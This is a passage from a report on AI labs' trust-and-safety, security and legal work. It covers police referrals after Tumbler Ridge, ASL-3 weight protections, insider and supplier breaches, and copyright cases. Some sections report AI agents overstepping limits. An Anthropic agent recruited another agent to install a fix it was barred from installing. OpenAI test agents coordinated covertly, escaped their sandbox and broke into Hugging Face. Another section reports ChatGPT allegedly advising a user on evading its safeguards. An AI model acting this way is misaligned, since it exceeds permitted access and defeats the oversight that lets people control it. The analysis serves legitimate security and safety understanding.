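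An investigator at either company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that the groups behind these operations usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models for different parts of the work. An earlier report with the same title, from 2025, described an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after OpenAI had acted against it. It was now using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video model.

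Threat reports help other companies, which can search their own systems for the methods described. But they are weak evidence of how well a company detects abuse, because investigators can write only about the operations they found, and the company chooses which of those to publish. A long report might reflect excellent detection or a lot of misuse.

### Warnings and bans

An investigation usually ends with someone losing access. Anthropic warns some users first and closes accounts in severe cases. OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

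OpenAI has recently added milder steps. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Constantin (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

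OpenAI also notifies parents in rare cases when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested these alerts on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating but received no alerts in those conversations, the institute reported in October in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Parents who rely on the alerts may assume that their child is well because they haven't received one.

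Bans often come late. The revenue Anthropic earned from customers it later found to be breaking its rules suggests that many of them had used its services a good deal before they were banned. Bans are also easy to get around, since opening a new account takes a few minutes. And once the company bans someone, it can no longer see what they are doing, which is a serious problem if they may be planning to kill people, though it hardly matters if they are a spammer.

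### Reports to the authorities

The companies contact the authorities far more often about child abuse than about violence. American law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of offenders is lower because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image and also counts supplementary reports, as it explained in an earlier child safety report.

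The police also come to OpenAI. Requests for data about its users rose sharply between the last two reporting periods.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account information, without conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI does not always comply with requests for user data. It reported that in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account information and 62 of 75 requests for content, but only one of ten emergency requests. *Trust & transparency* gives no total for banned accounts.

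Deciding whether to report a threat of violence is harder than deciding whether to report an illegal image, because the image is itself a crime, while a violent conversation may be fiction, a joke, an expression of anger or a plan. OpenAI staff investigate the most worrying cases further and assess the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In 2025 it applied that test to the account of a user in a small Canadian town and decided not to notify the police.

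### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educator before killing herself. About 25 people were injured.

Eight months before a mass shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI's systems flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account for possible violent intentions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that staff reviewed the account and the company banned it in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI has confirmed this account. It also confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). SOFX's *OpenAI leadership overruled staff warnings to report school shooter to police*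 said that employees had wanted to call the police but their leaders overruled them. SOFX is a minor outlet, and OpenAI has publicly explained the decision without saying who disagreed with it.

OpenAI's first reason was that the conversations did not appear to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its threshold at the time. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI also said it tries to avoid over-enforcement because a police visit can distress the person who opens the door.

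The second reason deserves more weight than it got. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and very few of them attack anyone, so a company that reported all of them would send armed officers to the homes of many harmless people. But the first reason shows a problem with the threshold, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT where or when it will happen. OpenAI had enough evidence to ban her, but the ban mostly protected its product.

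The shooter evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed to catch. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative after the attack, but the provincial government was unhappy about the timing. OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting, and the province says the company did not mention the account. OpenAI asked for the RCMP's contact details the day after the meeting.

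Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives and threatened legislation. On February 26 Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, with a list of changes (O'Leary, 2026). The most important was that a user would no longer have to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before OpenAI could refer the case (The Next Web, 2026). Mental health and behavioural experts would help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI would have a direct contact at the RCMP. OpenAI also promised better detection of banned users who return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. In a passage quoted by The Logic, O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules.

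OpenAI could have adopted the same rules a year earlier, which makes this a considerable admission. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. US Representatives Foushee and Thompson also criticised OpenAI for not sharing the flagged messages. Victims' families and survivors have sued, filing 30 new lawsuits in one week of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

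The same month, Mother Jones, an American magazine, published some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the magazine is right, OpenAI's failure was partly in how the model behaved, so a better referral rule would have fixed only some of it. OpenAI later tried and failed to keep the chat logs secret, Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

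### Referrals under the new rules

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will include anonymised examples, policy changes and data on how well the safeguards work.

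Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about two a day. Even if ChatGPT still had only the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025, that would be roughly one referral for every four million users. It is hard to say whether this is too few or too many. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI has not committed to publishing these in the new report either. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the lower threshold made.

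OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers over two months of conversations. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

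The lawyer has a point about the replies, whether or not the accusation is true. A threat someone types unprompted is different from one he types while a chatbot plays along. A reviewer at OpenAI can read both sides of the conversation before deciding whether to call the police, and a judge should be able to as well.

### Anthropic's tracking of threats and protests

Anthropic has drawn the opposite criticism. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, that the company was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development, which he described as a "pre-crime" approach. The staff involved are mainly corporate security officers, who protect Anthropic's buildings and executives, rather than the Safeguards team, which polices Claude.

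Much of Boguslaw's evidence comes from a podcast with two Anthropic security managers and the head of Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events. One manager said Samdesk had given them an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned, so they sent an executive to a hotel by another route and in through a service entrance. The other spoke of moving from reacting to events towards "predictive and preventative threat engagement". Boguslaw also found an advertisement for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, whose job would include tracking threats such as terrorism, crime and "activism".

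Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it follows concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", which allows it "to catch escalation patterns early". According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to the police.

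The hotel story is fairly ordinary, since most companies with famous executives would want to know about a demonstration outside, and avoiding a protest does not harm the protesters. The job advertisement is harder to defend because it lists activism, which is legal, among threats that are mostly crimes. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's own phrase, and his evidence does not show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for its political opponents.

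But conversations with Claude have led to at least one police report. In August The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had told the police about a man who wrote to Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man told the newspaper he was joking. Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw sees this as combining the drawbacks of reporting a user and of withholding information, and officers cannot easily assess the accusation without the messages. Still, after Tumbler Ridge, a company would find it very hard to justify ignoring such a message.

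A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will be pushed to disclose more to the police, even though the companies know that some of the people they name are not dangerous.

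## How the security teams were built

Besides tracking threats against Dario Amodei, security staff have to protect the company's models, research, customer data and offices. Both labs had to build up this work while their total staff was doubling or tripling in a year.

### What the labs have to protect

The weights are the most valuable thing a lab can lose. Classifiers and account bans have no effect on a stolen copy, and a lab can't revoke it like a stolen password. Training methods are valuable too, because a competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed. They are also harder to keep secret, since researchers have to discuss them. Customer data includes private conversations and businesses' confidential documents and code.

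Staff and buildings also need guards. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set a gate on fire. Authorities said he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had travelled from Texas to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

Criminals mostly want data they can sell or hold for ransom, while governments may want the technology itself. Fortune (2024) reported that hackers with suspected links to China had sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of this kind. Insiders are harder to stop because they already have a badge and a password. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. By the summer of 2026 both labs had also learned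 that their own AI agents could break into other organisations' computers.

### Anthropic's team and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's first chief information security officer (CISO), Jason Clinton, started in April 2023, a month after the company began selling access to Claude. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of that year, and his team handled detection and response (finding intruders and removing them), compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. Vitaly Gudanets has since become CISO, with Clinton as his deputy. When The Stack, a technology news site, reported the change, Anthropic was hiring specialists in incident response and cloud security.

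The team's largest published project was ASL-3, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its deployment protections rely mainly on classifiers, which at first blocked only information about biological weapons. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, ways of writing prompts that reliably defeat all of a system's protections. It pays outside researchers to report them and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks.

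The security half of ASL-3 is supposed to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but it leaves some out.

| Kind of attacker | Within the standard | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, activists and terrorists | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups | About ten groups with the resources or backing of a state |
| Competitors | Corporate espionage teams | |
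| Employees | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and anyone working for a state |
| States | Broad attacks that are not aimed at Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |

Anthropic left out the most capable states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This is reasonable for biological weapons, the danger Anthropic had in mind, since a government that capable can also hire biologists. The reasoning doesn't apply to a government that wants the model for its AI industry or army.

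Excluding employees is harder to defend. The policy defines the "sophisticated" insiders it excludes by their access, though the word suggests trained spies. An angry engineer with no special skill counts as sophisticated if he can request access to the right systems. He is also the kind of person a stolen model might help. Anthropic has controls that would hinder him, but the standard does not commit the company to stopping him.

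The most important of these controls is two-party approval. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. An outsider who steals one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights without fooling or recruiting somebody else.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are very large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, for example, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than nine days, giving the security team that long to notice it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and expected to lower them over time. It said it might eventually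 have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic considered the data limits fairly experimental, but most of ASL-3's more than 100 new security controls are familiar from other companies. For example, laptops run only approved software, changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and decoy systems attract intruders so that staff can spot them. The cloud companies that host Claude must have equivalent controls. Anthropic would probably have needed many of these controls anyway to win large customers.

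In the policy, Anthropic expected security to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, just inside that range, and it included people in "security-adjacent" roles. The same share of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September 2026 would be about 275.

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, partly because Anthropic doubts that any single developer can defend itself against the most capable states. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety and security goals. It grades its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as binding, so they are weaker than the 2025 rule that a model with certain abilities must have certain protections.

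### OpenAI's security from 2023

OpenAI says it began investing in security years before it had a product to sell. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) mentions safeguards against insiders and protection for unreleased model weights. Despite these investments, in early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work.

The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

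Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security. The executives' reasoning was sensible as far as customers were concerned, but OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year about a theft of information on how its technology worked, while telling governments that the technology might become dangerous.

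In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its four directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined in June. That September OpenAI reorganised the committee under an independent chair, without Altman. The committee was also to approve a combined safety and security framework that included OpenAI's criteria for launching models.

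In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security further. The company had become more worried about copying after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that January. OpenAI limited discussion of sensitive projects to cleared staff, kept some technology on offline computers, and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. Its policy was to keep its systems off the internet unless somebody approved access. These measures make theft harder, but they also make it harder for researchers to find out what their colleagues have learned.

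Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes these arrangements, including cybersecurity, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI must therefore explain its security to regulators as well as to its board.

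### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Security engineers traditionally read a project's design before anyone built it, and another programmer read each change before it went live. Anthropic could not keep this up. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company adds to its main codebase. Each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, so reading all of it by hand would take about eight times as many hours per engineer.

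Anthropic now sorts its code by risk. For the most sensitive parts, a person must approve every change. Elsewhere, several Claude agents review each change, with each agent looking for a narrow class of problem. Staff later check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. At first, a new reviewing agent can only post comments for a person to approve, while security staff try to get malicious changes past it.

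Claude also reviews new projects, and teams can approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk as low. This saved the engineers who used to do those reviews most of their time. When the security team finds a recurring type of flaw, it adds a warning to the instructions Claude reads while writing code.

Clinton reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This increase doesn't show that the comments are correct, though reviewers must now write a proof that each finding is valid. He estimates that the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so about two thirds would still have got through. Clinton argues that separate agents do not share blind spots. This seems too strong, since all of them are versions of Claude, which also wrote most of the code. Anthropic sells the tools he describes.

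Clinton described an Anthropic agent that investigated faults and could propose a fix but not install it. After an upgrade to its model, the agent used the company's messaging system to ask another Claude agent to install the fix. A human reviewer caught this. Clinton concluded that security staff should restrict what an agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on its instructions. Anthropic now logs its agents' actions and treats the agents as a new kind of insider threat.

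If Clinton is right about the savings, automation also reduces the engineering time security needs from other teams. When the company needed to rewrite old code to remove a systemic flaw, he used to have to ask every department for engineers to work on it for several quarters. Claude now does such a rewrite in days.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

At OpenAI, agents also asked each other for help, and nobody stopped them in time. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software. They used it to leave each other messages and eventually to get out of the test environment.

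OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to act before the break-in.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other messages on the internal service, then reached the internet | One team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
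| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–20 | Broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and published an account on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only on July 20, nine days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and disclosed it the following day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers'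 data or its products.

More monitoring software would not have fixed what went wrong on June 27. The monitoring tool had worked, and the staff on call correctly traced the activity to the test and found the agents' message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since its purpose was to make models attack things. A week later, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand why the messages mattered.

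OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In a later report, OpenAI attributed the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Outside experts thought the incident less surprising. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and existing tests had already suggested that such models could carry out this kind of attack. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw it mainly as a containment failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the main lessons were old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and monitoring the credentials that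 machines use. These criticisms are largely fair. The agents did find flaws unknown to the software's maker, which no ordinary checklist would have caught. But OpenAI was testing for exactly that ability, so it had more reason than most companies to expect it.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Three people working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But the investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the public account of the missed alert in June depends mostly on OpenAI.

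OpenAI has since blocked most routes from its research systems to the internet and extended its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though an attack is easier to detect after studying it, and in June an alert was not enough. A new rule about pausing seems more important, because the test on June 27 continued when nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

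These controls also slow researchers down. OpenAI said it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. Safety researchers who run experiments on the same systems presumably lose time too, which the security budget would not reflect. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. McKerchar recounts that it found three incidents in which Claude had compromised the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing the result, but its security team had not caught the incidents as they happened, and the earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

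### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI's security staff did better in the autumn against a suspected human insider. On September 30, employees found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) sets out the Justice Department's account. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. On October 5, prosecutors say, he entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. Security staff found a second, similar device in a bag that also contained his wallet.

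OpenAI reported the first device to the FBI and fired the engineer, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The FBI arrested him on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials believe he wanted to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

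He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that prosecutors claim the Saudi government originally paid for his wife and child to fly out of the country. His lawyer said the Saudi officer who later rebooked their flight was a relative.

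On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence's statement that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

OpenAI found the device quickly and had the footage to identify a suspect, though his motive is not yet known. But if the prosecutors are right, an engineer entered a restricted room more than once without permission. He also would not have needed access to any computer that held the weights, and two-party approval does not protect conversations.

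### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its own AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral.

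Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents reached only limited information from IT, sales and human resources. They did not reach the weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that staff had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

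The security startup could gain customers by embarrassing a famous company, and Anthropic was three weeks away from selling shares to the public, so both had a commercial reason to slant their accounts. They mostly agree on the facts, which suggest that Anthropic protects its weights much better than its office software. That priority is sensible, but a breach of the office software could also help an attacker reach the weights. The ASL-3 report lists coercing employees among the ways an attacker might do this, and someone who has read the staff's messages and salary records would know which employees to approach.

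Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. Anthropic had already faced another form of this problem in 2026, when unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to selected customers. Tom's Hardware traced this to a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, and that breach to the software LiteLLM. The users could run Mythos but did not have its weights. Anthropic's policy already required regular reviews of its suppliers' security, but a review would have had to cover the suppliers' suppliers as well to prevent this.

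## Legal, privacy and compliance work

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became a legal matter within weeks. On August 24, 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena (a legal demand for information) about the company's lack of oversight and safeguards. The European Commission and California followed. Lawyers have to decide what the company must hand over, what it may withhold and what it can safely say in public.

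Che Chang joined OpenAI as its second lawyer in 2021, the year after the company began selling access to GPT-3, and became general counsel, the head of the legal department, in July 2023. By October 2025 he had about 90 lawyers in a company of 3,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Chang said that in the first year they were mostly trying to "keep our head above water". OpenAI also sends a lot of work to outside firms, and by May 2026 it was using more than a dozen of the largest in America, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals* (2026).

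Anthropic had a handful of lawyers when Aparna Sridhar arrived from Google in about early 2024. Mehta (2026) reported in *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era* that Sridhar, now deputy general counsel, had roughly a dozen people on her own team. Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’* still called the department lean for a company of Anthropic's size. Mark Pike, an Anthropic lawyer, said Claude had cut privacy impact assessments, which check how a new product uses personal data, from two or three hours to 20 minutes. Anthropic sells Claude, so the figure may be too favorable.

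These lawyers do several different jobs, and most of the jobs began with a particular event.

| Job | What the lawyers do | What created the need |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agree terms with customers, cloud companies and owners of data | The first sales of model access |
| Privacy | Check how products use personal data and answer regulators | Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023 |
| Copyright | Defend training on other people's work | Authors' lawsuits, from 2023 |
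| Product liability | Defend claims that a model injured someone | Families' lawsuits, from August 2025 |
| Regulatory filings | Prepare safety documents and incident reports | EU duties from August 2025, California's from January 2026 |
| Share sale | Write the prospectus and later reports to investors | Draft S-1 filings in June 2026 |

Contracts get the least attention, although *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of the legal work is close to research. For example, Anthropic has advertised for a *Frontier Counsel* to advise its research and computing teams on acquiring data, managing risk and following new regulations.

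### Privacy regulators

OpenAI's first serious legal trouble was over privacy. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

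The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the alleged violations, which included failing to report the breach, not verifying users' ages and having no legal basis for training on personal data. The allegation about training was the most threatening to OpenAI, because removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult, while a company can add an age check in weeks.

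OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. After a hearing on March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the order on the first ground and did not consider the others. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court found that Italy's regulator had no authority to judge OpenAI, and did not find that the company had obeyed the law. European privacy law normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office, and OpenAI had made Ireland its base before Italy imposed the fine. OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine, but the legality of the training is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

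The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a long demand for information in July 2023. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) describes the demand's two main subjects as data security and harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. A model can damage someone's reputation by falsely stating that they committed a crime. The FTC also asked for OpenAI's public statements about its products' accuracy and risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. The FTC does not seem to have announced a result.

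### Copyright

Six groups of authors and publishers sued OpenAI within about six months in 2023. The company hired its first litigator, Renny Hwang, just after the first suit. The New York Times sued that December. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result serves a different purpose from the original.

The Times case, which now includes other news publishers, covers 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that the case was awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The federal government has told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers reply that OpenAI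 and Microsoft want to be free to copy entire articles.

The two sides also dispute how often ChatGPT reproduces articles word for word. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 such outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI chose and paid the expert. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had just one chat a week, the same rate would produce nearly 1,000 such outputs a week. The publishers also object to the copying that took place during training.

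OpenAI has reduced the risk by buying licences from companies such as The Washington Post and Shutterstock. It has been less cautious with new products. When it launched its video app Sora 2 in autumn 2025, copyright owners had to opt out to keep their characters out of videos. Three days later, after film studios objected, Altman said characters would appear only if their owners opted in. Chang maintained that the launch had followed a "thoughtful, deliberative process", so the lawyers seem to have accepted the risk in advance.

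Anthropic's largest copyright case ended in a settlement. Authors sued the company in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies of them was not. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. On September 5, 2025, the authors' lawyers announced that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion (Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025)). That is about $3,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 works covered (Webb and Sigmon's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* (2025)). Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval later that month.

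Anthropic paid so much, despite having won on the main question, because the possible damages were so large. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. For 500,000 works, the maximum is $75 billion, and the ordinary minimum of $750 a work comes to $375 million. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) called the case an existential risk to the business.

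Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, noted that books cost about $20 on average and said Anthropic "should've just bought them" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*). At that price, 500,000 books would have cost $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement. A lawyer who had insisted on buying them at the start could have saved Anthropic nearly $1.5 billion. Music publishers and Reddit were still suing Anthropic when it settled.

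### Injured users and California's lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Several other families sued that November. The families rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product or a missing warning. OpenAI has argued that Raine broke its terms of use. A usage policy can therefore become a legal defence, although it does little to protect a distressed teenager who has never read it.

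A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls. The timing suggests the lawsuit at least sped them up. More cases have followed, most recently those from Tumbler Ridge.

State governments are also investigating harm to users. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI pointed to its parental tools, its age-prediction system and its ban on advertising aimed at children (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

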